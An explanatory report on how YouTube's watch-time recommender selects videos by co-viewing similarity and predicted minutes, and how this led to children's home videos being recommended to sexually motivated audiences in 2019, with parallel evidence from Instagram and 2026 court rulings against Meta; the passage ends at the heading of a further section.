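# Recommender systems that maximise watch time: how choosing similar videos causes harm, and what explanations and audits can reveal

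## How a recommender that maximises watch time chooses videos

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items a user sees, such as products in an online shop, songs in a playlist or the next video on a video platform. YouTube puts its recommendations mainly on the homepage and in the "Up next" panel beside the video now playing. These recommendations account for more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post on YouTube's blog by the engineer Cristos Goodrow.

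*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), a paper by three YouTube engineers, described a recommender with two stages. One neural network cut millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and another ranked those candidates by predicted watch time, the length of time a user was expected to play each video. YouTube has since replaced much of this system, but choosing videos by similarity and ranking them by predicted watch time are still the two ideas needed to understand what goes wrong.

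### From views to watch time

When YouTube started work on recommendations in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Later versions favoured videos that were likely to get views, which producers could attract with a tempting title even if the video didn't deliver what it promised. Business Insider reported Goodrow's example of a user who wants footage of a fight, clicks on a video, and gets a man in his living room talking about the punch. The user then tries another video, and another, and the software counted each of these clicks as a success. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in search and suggestions. Goodrow later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change.

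YouTube also had a commercial reason to focus on watch time. In a 2012 post for video makers, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it said that its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, while the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the site had "a lot of growing to do". It would now favour videos that lengthened the whole visit, counting views that came after the suggested video too. Longer visits would also bring video makers more revenue, it said. The post treats extra viewing as a sign that viewers are happier with what they find, but it offers no independent check on this, because the improvements it cites, such as a longer average view, are also measures of viewing.

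Watch time is an implicit signal, which means the system infers interest from behaviour without asking. An explicit signal is something the user deliberately tells the system, such as a survey answer or a press of "Not interested". Every visit produces implicit signals, but explicit ones are scarce, partly because people do not know how to send them. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested YouTube's controls and surveyed users. "Not interested" removed unwanted recommendations better than any other control, but nearly half of the respondents had never heard of it. Respondents who knew of it thought, contrary to the test results, that "Don't recommend channel" worked better.

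The engineers wrote that they rarely observed satisfaction itself and instead modelled "noisy implicit feedback signals", as quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a computer scientist's summary of their paper. They argued that watch time captures engagement better than clicks, because ranking by clicks promotes deceptive videos that people abandon. Engagement here means any measurable use of the service, such as watching, clicking, liking, sharing or returning.

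### Finding candidates: who else watched this?

YouTube has too many videos to run a careful prediction for each one every time somebody opens the homepage. The first stage, candidate generation, therefore uses similarity to make a rough selection. In Goodrow's example, the system may suggest jazz to a tennis fan who has never played a jazz video on the site if other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz.

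The evidence in that example is co-viewing: the same people watched both videos. A raw count of shared viewers would make every video look related to the biggest hits, because nearly every audience overlaps with a huge one. A standard remedy divides by the size of the two audiences:

similarity(i, j) = shared viewers of i and j / √(viewers of i × viewers of j)

Similarity runs from 0, when nobody has watched both videos, to 1, when the two audiences are identical. Suppose 10,000 people watched a tennis video and 2,500 watched a jazz concert, with 1,000 people in both groups. The similarity is 1,000 / √(10,000 × 2,500) = 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. A pop hit with 4 million viewers shares 2,000 of them with the tennis video, twice as many as the concert does, but its similarity is only 2,000 / 200,000 = 0.01, so the concert becomes the candidate.

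When choosing similar videos goes wrong, the result is usually just dull. YouTube (2019) acknowledged complaints from viewers who saw endless cookie videos after watching one snickerdoodle recipe, and it began recommending videos from a wider range of topics.

Counting pairs is of limited use on a site as large as YouTube, where most pairs of videos have no viewer in common. The 2016 system therefore learned to represent each user and video as an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, so that related users and videos lie close together. To compute a user's embedding, the system averaged the embeddings of the videos they had watched and, separately, those of the words in their past searches, then fed both averages into a neural network. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) lists the other inputs as region, device type, gender, age, and whether the user was logged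 in.

The network then had one task, which was to predict the next video this person would watch. The notes in *System Overview* (2020) give the formula. With u for the user's embedding and v_i for that of video i,

P(next watch is i) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

The dot product v · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when both point the same way. For example, a catalogue might have three videos, with embeddings of two numbers each. If the user is (2, 1), a tennis video (2, 0), a jazz concert (1, 1) and a make-up tutorial (−1, 1), the dot products are 4, 3 and −1. After the exponentials and the division, the predicted probabilities are about 73 per cent for tennis, 27 per cent for jazz and 0.5 per cent for make-up.

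During training, the software uses each real viewing to move the user's embedding and that of the video watched next closer together. It also pushes away the embeddings of a sample of videos the user did not watch. It uses only a sample because summing over millions of videos at every step would take too long. Videos with the same audience are pulled towards the same users, so their embeddings end up near each other. The embeddings therefore also reflect co-viewing, but the software learns it through training instead of counting it directly. Candidate generation in 2016 did not use the content of a video's images or soundtrack.

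After training, the system finds candidates by searching for the few hundred video embeddings whose dot products with the user's embedding are largest. Google's *Retrieval*, a lesson for developers, explains that the system can also start from the embedding of the video now playing, instead of the user's, and fetch its neighbours.

The engineers trained the network to predict the next video a person watched, using only what that person had watched before it. This worked better than hiding a random video from the person's history and predicting it from the rest, because people follow series in order and often start with an artist's best-known work before moving into smaller niches. A network trained this way learns the order in which people usually move between videos, including from popular videos to niche ones, as well as which videos are related.

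### Ranking by expected minutes

The ranking network handles only a few hundred videos, so it can use hundreds of features for each. The Morning Paper reports that the most informative features describe the user's past interactions with the video and similar ones, so similarity affects the ranking too. The network scores each video separately, and the software sorts the list by score.

The score comes from a modified form of logistic regression. Each time YouTube displays a video as a suggestion counts as one impression, which the user either clicks or doesn't. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the probability of a click. Covington and colleagues instead weighted each clicked impression by the number of minutes the user then watched, and gave each unclicked impression a weight of one.

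To see what this does, take N impressions with identical features, of which k led to clicks with watch times T₁ to T_k. The model must give all of them the same probability p, and training picks the p that maximises

(T₁ + … + T_k) × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (T₁ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

The left side is the odds. In an unweighted regression, the odds would equal clicks divided by non-clicks, but here they equal total minutes watched divided by unclicked impressions. YouTube wanted the expected minutes per impression, which is total minutes divided by all impressions. This nearly equals the odds when few people click. The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* explains the approximation and gives a more formal proof.

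Two invented videos show the effect on the order.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 2 | 10 |
| Total minutes | 200 | 400 |
| Unclicked impressions | 900 | 960 |
| Learned odds | 200/900 ≈ 0.22 | 400/960 ≈ 0.42 |
| Minutes per impression | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Video B ranks higher, although fewer than half as many people chose to watch it. Under the rule used before 2012, video A would have ranked higher, with 100 views to B's 40. A video can therefore rise by keeping a minority of people watching for a long time, whatever the rest (here, 960 people) thought of the suggestion. That is a good result if the 40 viewers are learning to repair a boiler, but the system would rank the video just as high if they were unable to stop watching.

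The odds exceed the true average watch time per impression by a factor of N / (N − k), which is 1.11 for video A and 1.04 for video B, so the formula slightly favours videos that people click on more often. This changes little at ordinary click rates, but if half of all impressions led to clicks, the factor would be two. With 1,000 impressions each, a one-minute clip with 500 clicks would score 500/500 = 1.0, and a video with 50 clicks of 14 minutes each would score 700/950 ≈ 0.74. The clip would rank higher even though the longer video was watched for more minutes per impression (0.7 against 0.5).

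The engineers used A/B tests, which randomly give some users one version and others another, to make the final decision about which version of the system to keep. This guards against keeping a model that predicts well on old data but works poorly for live users. An A/B test cannot correct the choice of goal, because somebody still has to decide which measure determines the better version.

### Recommendations become the next training data

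The system learns from what people watched, which depends on what it showed them. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, so that one in ten people who notice either one will click on it. The first is at the top of the list, where all 1,000 users notice it, and the second is lower down, where 250 do. The log then records 100 clicks for the first and 25 for the second. A model trained on that log estimates that the first is four times as attractive and keeps it on top, so the first video gets more clicks in the next log too.

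A press report, *YouTube is experimenting with ways to make its algorithm even more addictive*, describes how YouTube's researchers tried to correct this loop. They gave less weight to a click on a video near the top of the sidebar and more weight to a click far down, which the user had to scroll to reach. In the example above, a weight of four on the lower clicks would restore the tie. The researchers tested the correction on live users and measured significantly more engagement.

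As another defence, the 2016 system trained on views that its own recommendations had not caused, such as plays of YouTube videos embedded in other websites. According to the 2017 summary of the paper, the system suffers from an "exploitation problem" without this data. Engineers say a recommender exploits when it keeps serving known interests and explores when it tries something new to learn more, so the term doesn't imply that anybody is taking advantage of the viewer.

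Both remedies treat the loop as a measurement error and help the system estimate what users would have clicked on if the list had been neutral. Neither deals with the possibility that a month of recommendations changes what a person wants to see, since the changed taste then enters the data as a genuine preference. Video makers also respond to the loop. In the 2012 post, YouTube promised them detailed watch-time statistics, which they could use to see which videos hold an audience and make more like them. The imitations then attract the same audience, and co-viewing places them beside the originals.

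### Why minutes misstate interest

The simplest distortion is a bias towards long videos. A one-minute clip that every viewer finishes can add less watch time per click than a long lecture that most viewers abandon. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that video makers often ask YouTube whether it is better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. The longer video gets more watch time (3 minutes against 2.5), but viewers see a larger share of the shorter one (50 per cent against 30). YouTube answered that people tend to be more satisfied when they watch a larger share of a video, but that neither measure is better in general, because it depends on the user and the video.

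Dividing watch time by video length to correct for duration introduces another error. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* that every completed video then gets the same top score. They describe two users who both play a 30-second video to the end. One has had enough and the other would have kept watching, but the log shows 30 seconds and 100 per cent for both.

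Their proposal is to estimate the counterfactual watch time, meaning how long the user would have watched if the video had been long enough. Write w for the observed time, w* for the counterfactual time and d for the video's length. Then

w = min(w*, d)

The log records how long a user was willing to watch only if they stop before the end. If they finish the video, that time is known only to be at least the video's length, d. This happens more often with short videos, because they are easier to finish.

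Nobody can observe w* directly, so the evidence for it is how well it explains patterns in real logs. Zhao and colleagues looked at KuaiRand and WeChat, two datasets of viewing on Chinese video apps. Among videos that people had played to the end, the longer ones drew likes and forwards more often, which suggests that finishing a short video is weaker evidence of interest. People also replayed short videos more. When videos were exactly 30 seconds long, most people skipped almost at once or watched to the end, and few left in the middle. A bell curve of intended watch times, cut off at zero and at 30 seconds, would produce that pattern, but so would other things, such as viewers letting a clip run because the end is near. The likes and forwards are better evidence because they are not derived from viewing time.

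The method converts counterfactual minutes into an interest score using a model of the viewer from economics. In this model, each further second brings some reward but takes some time, and the viewer stops when the reward is no longer worth more than the time. The method recommended more accurately than earlier corrections in tests on three datasets and in a live A/B test. But the model assumes that people stop when watching no longer benefits them. For viewers who watch what they do not value, a case that other researchers have modelled formally, the correction moves the score in the wrong direction. When such a viewer sits through a clip, it overestimates their interest even further, as if they had wanted to watch more.

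YouTube's own staff have admitted this too. Goodrow wrote of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. In a YouTube overview summarised by Social Media Today, a product manager named Alves explained that watch time is imperfect because spending longer on something does not mean feeling good about it afterwards. Better statistics can reduce length bias, which is a measurement problem, but regret is harder to address because the viewer really did spend that time watching, even though they would not have chosen to.

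### Surveys and competing objectives

YouTube's main response has been to survey users, asking them to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone would have answered. YouTube tests the model by keeping some real answers out of the training data and comparing the predictions with them. This is sound practice, but it checks the model only on people who answer surveys, so it cannot show whether the model predicts equally well for those who never respond, perhaps because they are tired or very young.

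A ranking rule with a satisfaction term can reverse the order of the two videos in the table. Suppose, for illustration, that the system multiplied expected minutes by the predicted share of viewers who would give four or five stars. If 90 per cent would do so for video A and 40 per cent for video B, A scores 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and B scores 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16. The effect in practice depends on the term's weight, which YouTube has not published. YouTube's leaflet for the public groups its measures of a video's performance into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and surveys), but does not explain how the system weighs them against each other.

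The turn towards satisfaction began in 2016, the year of the engineers' paper, according to a spokeswoman quoted in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). The journalists' sources described two newer internal metrics. One covered all time spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones, and the company had not yet decided how to calculate it. Besides recommendations, these metrics influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers. Bergen and Shaw noted that this left the company in an awkward position, because most of its income comes from advertising, which earns most when as many people as possible watch for as long as possible.

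They also reported the objection that loyal fans press "like" and give glowing survey answers whatever the video contains. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, looked at the five latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, and counted more than 30 likes for every dislike. Dislikes can also mislead when a crowd agrees to press "dislike" in protest, as happened to YouTube's year-in-review video in 2018. A survey can show that a viewer regrets the time spent, but it can't measure harm to other people, which may arise precisely because viewers like what they see.

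Goodrow conceded as much, giving the example of people who are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For such cases YouTube added a layer that can override the engagement signals. Human evaluators rate videos against published guidelines, software learns to imitate their ratings, and the system demotes videos that come close to breaking the site's rules. Goodrow argued that this reduces viewing less than critics suppose, because watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. This is useful evidence against the idea that sensational material always increases watch time. But the figure is an average over the whole site, so it doesn't show what happened among the viewers who had watched the most of these videos.

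### What is public about the systems of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent account of YouTube's recommender, *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), covers candidate generation. It describes a system built on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. YouTube already uses this system to find candidates for both long videos and Shorts, its feed of brief vertical clips. The system predicts the next video in a viewing history as a language model predicts the next word in a text, so it must represent videos in a form it can process like words.

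Each video therefore gets a Semantic ID, a short sequence of codes that works like a shelf mark in a library. The first code picks one of 2,048 broad groups, the next picks one of 1,024 finer divisions, and so on, so related videos begin with the same codes. The software derives the codes from a video's text, images and sound, which the candidate stage of 2016 ignored. Training also makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch together and less similar for others. When the researchers removed this step, the system's top ten guesses included the right next video in 12.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.4 per cent. The model's labels for videos thus still reflect the old assumption that two videos with a shared audience belong together.

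To produce candidates, the model takes up to about a hundred of a user's most recent watches, including how long each lasted and what fraction of the video the user played, and generates the codes of likely next videos. Engineers train it on clicked videos, which they sample according to a reward they designed by hand from engagement and satisfaction signals. They retrain it continuously on new data, so the feedback loop remains.

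He and colleagues compared PLUM's suggestions with those of the best system then in production. PLUM spread its recommendations much more widely, with 95 per cent of impressions covering 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts. Users clicked on long videos 1.42 times as often and watched each one for 0.72 times as long, but played 1.32 times as large a share of it, which suggests that PLUM favours shorter videos that people finish. Multiplying the click ratio by the watch-time ratio gives 1.02, so the two systems are almost level on long videos when measured by minutes per impression, the standard of 2016. For Shorts the same product is about 1.5, a clear gain. When the engineers added PLUM's candidates to the live system, YouTube's measure of satisfaction rose by 0.06 per cent for long videos and 0.39 per cent for Shorts. These changes are small, but the service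 has billions of users.

Other companies are moving in the same direction. *GenRec* (2026), a paper from Netflix, lists PLUM alongside similar systems at Spotify and at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use Semantic IDs in ranking, the stage that determines what a user finally sees. YouTube has not published a current formula for that stage like the one Covington and colleagues gave. In June 2026, its help page listed signals without weights. It said that the homepage relies mainly on watch history, "Up next" relies mainly on the video now playing, and surveys help the system understand satisfaction, "not just watch time".

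Incentives for video makers also changed in 2026. Mint's *YouTube is changing the view game. Creators may have to chase attention* reported that from 24 August YouTube counts a view as soon as a video starts, even if the viewer leaves immediately, and tracks continued watching separately as "engaged views". This makes the public view count easier to inflate than it was at the time of the living-room fight videos, but video makers' income still depends on interaction and viewing time, according to Infobae's *YouTube castigará los videos resubidos* (2026). Infobae also reported that YouTube was changing its Shorts recommendations to give less reach to channels that re-upload other people's videos without adding anything of their own, which suggests that signals from viewers had not held back this kind of imitation.

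### Exploitative selection

A similarity of 0.2 between two videos measures how much their audiences overlap, but not why. The shared viewers may have a hobby in common, be in the same kind of distress, or seek out videos of children for a sexual purpose. The overlap may also arise because producers have copied a popular video closely enough to attract its viewers. The watch-time score doesn't record why people watch either, since ten minutes of delight and ten minutes of compulsion add the same amount to the total.

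"Exploitative selection" is this report's working name for the harmful cases, in which a recommender gains watch time either from a viewer's vulnerability, against what that viewer would endorse, or by serving an audience that harms others. Engineers use "exploitation" differently, to mean only the use of known interests. Exploitative selection can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because a formula that rewards minutes watched can be enough to produce it.

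The two halves of the definition require different evidence. The first requires evidence of what the viewer would endorse, which can't be inferred from long hours or lowbrow taste. A man who watches chess for three hours every evening and would gladly do so again has received a service. His logged watch time could be the same if he had spent those hours on videos that he kept marking "Not interested" and said he wished would stop coming. For the second half, the viewer's approval doesn't rule out harm, because the person harmed may be someone in the video.

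## Family videos of children on YouTube, 2019

In 2019 a ten-year-old girl from a suburb of Rio de Janeiro and her friend uploaded a video of themselves playing in a backyard pool. It had thousands of views a few days later and eventually reached 400,000. The girl's mother, Christiane C., had not worried about the video, but she was frightened when she saw that number. The New York Times reported in June 2019, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that YouTube was recommending the video to people who watched other videos of lightly dressed children, and that it often led people from sexual content to such videos.

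The pool video and most of the others that the recommender grouped with it were innocent. The selection was exploitative because of the audience it served, and the girl in the pool was the person at risk.

### A map of recommendations in Brazil

Three researchers came across these videos by accident. Jonas Kaiser and Yasodara Córdova, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, and Adrian Rauchfleisch, of National Taiwan University, were studying YouTube's influence in Brazil. SBS's *How YouTube radicalised Brazil* describes how a server in Brazil entered a popular channel or search term, opened YouTube's top recommendations, then opened the recommendations for each of those, repeating this thousands of times. The links it recorded formed a map of where YouTube sends its viewers. The team also followed YouTube's separate recommendations for whole channels, to check that the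 pattern was not just noise in its recommendations for single videos.

In *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) started from 451 channels, made up of political channels, conspiracy channels and the top 250 on a statistics site. Adding the channels that those owners promoted brought the list to 1,851, and five rounds of following YouTube's channel recommendations expanded it to 12,341. Software sorted the network into communities, which are groups of channels with many links among themselves. When the researchers looked closely at the largest communities, they unexpectedly found a set of sexually suggestive channels. They took the most-viewed videos on these channels since January 2018, collected YouTube's top 20 recommendations for each, and looked for communities again. One community consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children.

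In many cases, recommendations that started from sexual content placed more and more emphasis on youth, then switched to home videos of children and kept supplying them almost without end. This fits two senses of "rabbit hole", because the feed moves to more extreme content and, once the children's videos begin, also narrows.

The server always followed the top suggestions, whatever the videos contained, so the map shows what YouTube recommended but not how many people followed the recommendations. View counts give some evidence of that. On some channels that seemed to belong to a parent or a child, most of the videos Kaiser and Rauchfleisch inspected had three or four views, while one had over 250,000. The difference they reported was what the child was wearing. They inspected only a few videos, but a gap that large is hard to explain by views from relatives and friends.

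Only YouTube has the viewing logs, so outsiders have to infer who the other viewers were. The evidence comes from the neighbouring videos in the network, what the popular videos had in common, and earlier reporting. In February 2019, Wired and other outlets reported that predators were using YouTube's comments to guide one another to videos of children. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that some viewers were sexually motivated, but it doesn't show what share of the 400,000 views came from them. Some people may have just clicked on whatever was at the top of the list.

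The map also shows that more than half of the channels in the network eventually led to the problematic cluster, though most of these were over ten recommendations away. Somebody who started with politics or entertainment would rarely have reached it, but the distance was much shorter for somebody already watching sexual content.

### One similarity score, two audiences

YouTube's software could produce this by counting shared viewers, without identifying the audience as predatory. Suppose two home videos each have 100 viewers, 60 of whom watched both. The formula given earlier divides the number of shared viewers by the square root of the product of the audience sizes, so the similarity is 60 / √(100 × 100) = 0.6.

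The same score of 0.6 can come from very different audiences. Suppose the two videos come from girls in the same school class, and the 60 shared viewers are relatives and classmates. Alternatively, the girls might never have met, and 50 of the 60 might be strangers who arrived from sexual content. Because the score is the same, the software offers the second video to people who have watched the first in both cases. In the first case, it might show a grandmother a video of her granddaughter's friend, which she may well enjoy, but in the second it shows strangers who came from sexual content a video of another child.

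The wider data do contain some evidence of the difference. Suppose a sexually suggestive video has 10,000 viewers. If 50 of them are among the 100 viewers of the first girl's video, the similarity between the two videos is 50 / √(100 × 10,000) = 0.05. If the girl's viewers are instead relatives and classmates, perhaps two people have watched both, which gives 0.002. Anyone comparing the two figures would be alarmed by the larger one, but a recommender based on co-viewing responds to it by showing the girl's video to more of the 10,000.

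The new views then become training data. If 100 of the pool video's 400,000 views came from people who knew the girls, that would be 0.025 per cent, and almost all the recorded viewers would be strangers. The system's estimate of the video's audience is accurate by then, because its recommendations helped bring those viewers to the video.

Three kinds of evidence could distinguish the two possibilities, though each has gaps. One is the shared viewers' earlier watch history. If a fifth of all viewers had recently watched sexual content, we would expect about 12 of the 60 shared viewers to have done so by chance, so 50 would be far more than expected. But this test misses people who watch without logging in or keep a separate account for the purpose. It also misses anyone who watches only videos of children, because their history can look like a parent's.

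How viewers reached a video is more direct evidence, since a log can record that they clicked a recommendation beside a sexual video. This evidence is most useful early on, before the children's videos are recommended beside one another. After that, most viewers reach each video from another home video, so the last step looks harmless and an investigator would have to trace the route back through many steps. Tracing would still miss people who followed a link from a comment or an outside forum, because they would leave no trail of recommendations.

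The third comparison is between a video's audience and the uploader's usual audience. The researchers had a crude version of this in channels where one video had 250,000 views and the videos around it had three or four. The comparison fails for a child's first upload, because there is no usual audience yet, and for accounts that collect other families' videos, because their usual audience may be the harmful one. It would also flag a video of a toddler's funny remark that became popular for good reasons.

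YouTube could have combined all three because it had the logs, but neither the family nor outsiders could. The explanations platforms give for a recommendation would not have helped either, because they refer only to the viewer's own history, and the evidence lies in what thousands of other people watched.

### What YouTube said and did

YouTube denied that there was a rabbit-hole effect. Jennifer O'Connor, its product director for trust and safety, told the New York Times that it was not clear that the recommender necessarily takes people in one direction or another. For the average viewer, her statement fits the finding that the videos were more than ten steps from most channels, but it doesn't address the finding about people who started from sexual content.

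In the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids' videos to pedophiles*, Kaiser said that the decision to go down the rabbit hole is always the user's, but that the algorithm creates a context that makes it easier. The user's choice helps the platform's defence much less when the harm falls on a child who had no say in the matter than when it falls on the user.

After the newspaper alerted YouTube, the company removed several videos but left many others up, including some that fake accounts had apparently uploaded. The recommender also immediately stopped linking some of the videos together. YouTube said this was probably the result of routine adjustments, not a deliberate change. That may be true, as the company alters the system often, but nobody outside could check. While the journalists were waiting for comment, YouTube also shut down the channel recommendations that the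 study had relied on, saying that people rarely used them. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch published their method only because the shutdown had made it impossible to repeat. They had skipped an academic paper, which would have taken at least a year to appear, and had reported the channels to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

YouTube responded publicly with *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, which said that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news, broke no rules and that people had posted them innocently. This is correct, which is why removing videos could not solve the problem. YouTube had removed more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child safety rules in the first quarter of 2019, most of them before they had ten views, but the pool video did not break those rules.

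The post also said that YouTube had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors, barred younger children from live-streaming without a visible adult, and improved the software that looks for videos that may put minors at risk. It had also begun to limit recommendations of tens of millions of videos showing minors "in risky situations". Later that month, YouTube's *Giving you more control over your Homepage and Up Next videos* (2019) announced new ways for viewers to adjust their recommendations. Those controls don't protect children in this case, because a viewer who wants such videos has no reason to reject them.

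### The price of turning recommendations off

The researchers said YouTube could prevent this from happening again by not recommending videos of children at all. YouTube could already identify such videos automatically. It declined to make the change because recommendations are the largest source of traffic, and removing them would hurt the "creators" who depend on that traffic.

YouTube said at the time that recommendations produced 70 per cent of views. If it had stopped recommending videos of children, a family channel with that share and a million views a month would have fallen to 300,000, unless other traffic replaced the loss, and its income would have fallen too. The family in Rio would have lost almost no views that they wanted.

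MIT Technology Review's *YouTube's algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* criticised the decision harshly, saying YouTube had judged that the risk of upsetting video makers outweighed the benefit of not aiding paedophiles. That fairly describes the option YouTube rejected, but gives little attention to the measures it did take. YouTube had disabled comments to protect children even though this disadvantaged video makers, who complained. It also had a commercial reason to disable them. KTVU's *YouTube updates policy to ban unaccompanied kids from live-streaming* reports that Disney, Nestlé and other advertisers withdrew their spending after the revelations about comments in February.

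YouTube's compromise is weak because it depends on judging the video, when the danger comes from the audience. In the two worlds above, the home videos could be identical, so software that examines only the content must either restrict both, in which case the grandmother loses her suggestion, or allow both. The software will also make mistakes. If 20 million videos needed protection and it missed one in a hundred, 200,000 would remain unprotected. YouTube did not give an error rate in its post.

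As a middle course, YouTube could recommend a child's video to strangers only if the uploader asks. That would protect families like Christiane's and do little harm to professional channels. But the children on professional channels would be no safer, and the person giving permission would be a parent who earns money from the views.

How much weight to give the children's interests depends partly on how the exposure affects them. The New York Times found that some of the videos included links to the children's social media accounts. Marcus Rogers, a psychologist at Purdue University, told the newspaper that adults who chat with children online are often very skilled at manipulating them. Rogers and other psychologists also warned that showing such videos beside mainstream sexual content, with high view counts, could weaken the taboo against sexualising children. These are expert opinions,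 not measurements of what happened to the children in the videos. Still, the possible harm is severe and the child can't consent to the risk, while not recommending the videos would mostly mean lost traffic. That favours not recommending them by default and requiring somebody to justify exceptions, but YouTube chose to recommend them by default.

### The same pattern on Instagram

The best later evidence comes from Meta's Instagram. In 2023, journalists created accounts for adult users that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage and preteen influencers. The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram's algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children* reports that Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, began to mix sexualised footage of children with sexual videos of adults. After the accounts also followed some of those children's followers, the recommendations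 got worse.

This second step is informative because the reporters changed whom the accounts resembled and then watched the feed change, whereas the researchers in Brazil could only observe links that already existed. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that niche content gives a much stronger signal than content of general interest, which is also why the similarity formula divides by audience size. Meta objected that the tests were a manufactured experience that did not represent what billions of users see. This is a sound objection to using the tests to judge how common such feeds are, but the reporters were testing what Instagram recommends to an adult who follows children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection got similar results in its own tests.

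Meta had faced the same choice as YouTube. Vaishnavi J, its former head of youth policy, said a safety review shortly before Meta introduced Reels in 2020 had advised the company either to improve detection or not to recommend any videos of minors. J said Meta did neither at the time. A Meta vice president disputed that the company had neglected child safety and said it had tested Reels for nearly a year with robust controls.

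Some recommendations directly assisted crimes. In 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* described large networks of accounts whose operators, apparently minors, advertised illegal images of themselves. The researchers also found such networks on Twitter, but considered Instagram the most important platform for them, partly because its recommendations helped buyers and sellers find each other.

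An experiment with advertisements came closest to isolating the effect of a child's picture. Keller and Valentino-DeVries (2024), in *On Instagram, a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex With a 5-Year-Old*, followed up a complaint from a jewellery maker whose advertisements had reached almost only men. They paid to promote photographs of a necklace and a top, some with a child wearing the items and some showing the items alone. They aimed both kinds at people interested in subjects such as childhood and dance, a group that Meta's tool estimated to be 32 per cent men. Men made up 64 per cent of the audience for the photographs of the items alone and 95 per cent for those with the child.

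Piotr Sapiezynski, who tests online algorithms at Northeastern University, explained that advertisers compete to reach women, so men are easier to reach. This could explain the rise from 32 to 64 per cent, but not the rise from 64 to 95, because reaching women cost the same for both sets of pictures. Meta blamed the low quality of the advertisements, which came from new accounts and had no text, but Sapiezynski pointed out that this was also true of the pictures without the child. The more likely cause is that software matched the child's image to similar images and to the people who had responded to those. The men who responded included four convicted sex offenders, though some men said they had written out of concern.

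The test concerned paid advertising, which uses a different system from the one that recommends videos, but Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist, said the models behind the two are very similar. The experience of small businesses also suggests that the extra male audience had little interest in buying. The owner of a dancewear shop said that men made up up to 75 per cent of her audience when she did not exclude them, and that few of them bought anything.

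By 2026 a court had examined Meta's internal records. In March a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million after finding that it had harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, according to WXXI News' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with the community's rights. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) found that Meta's recommenders suggest children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to children, when they predict that this will produce engagement.

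The court cited an internal Meta document from June 2019, the month of the reports about YouTube. It stated that users who follow minors' accounts will get recommendations for similar accounts, and that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The court's finding gives no comparable figure for other adults, so it does not show how much of that share was due to the groomers' own behaviour. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80 per cent of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Biedscheid concluded that the most significant harm in sexual exploitation comes from recommended connections between adults and adolescents. The judge exempted WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, partly because it doesn't recommend people or content.

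Other cases in 2026 dealt with different harms. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that in March a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta negligent in a case about young people's compulsive use. In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers, and promised changes to Instagram and Facebook.

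The New Mexico order requires part of what the researchers had asked of YouTube seven years earlier. For five years, Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 in the state to an adult with no connection to them. But Biedscheid refused to order changes to the algorithms' design, calling the state's requests vague and likely to violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal. As worded, the ban covers only minors' accounts, so it does not apply when a parent posts videos of a young daughter from their own account.

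## Disturbing cartoons for children on YouTube

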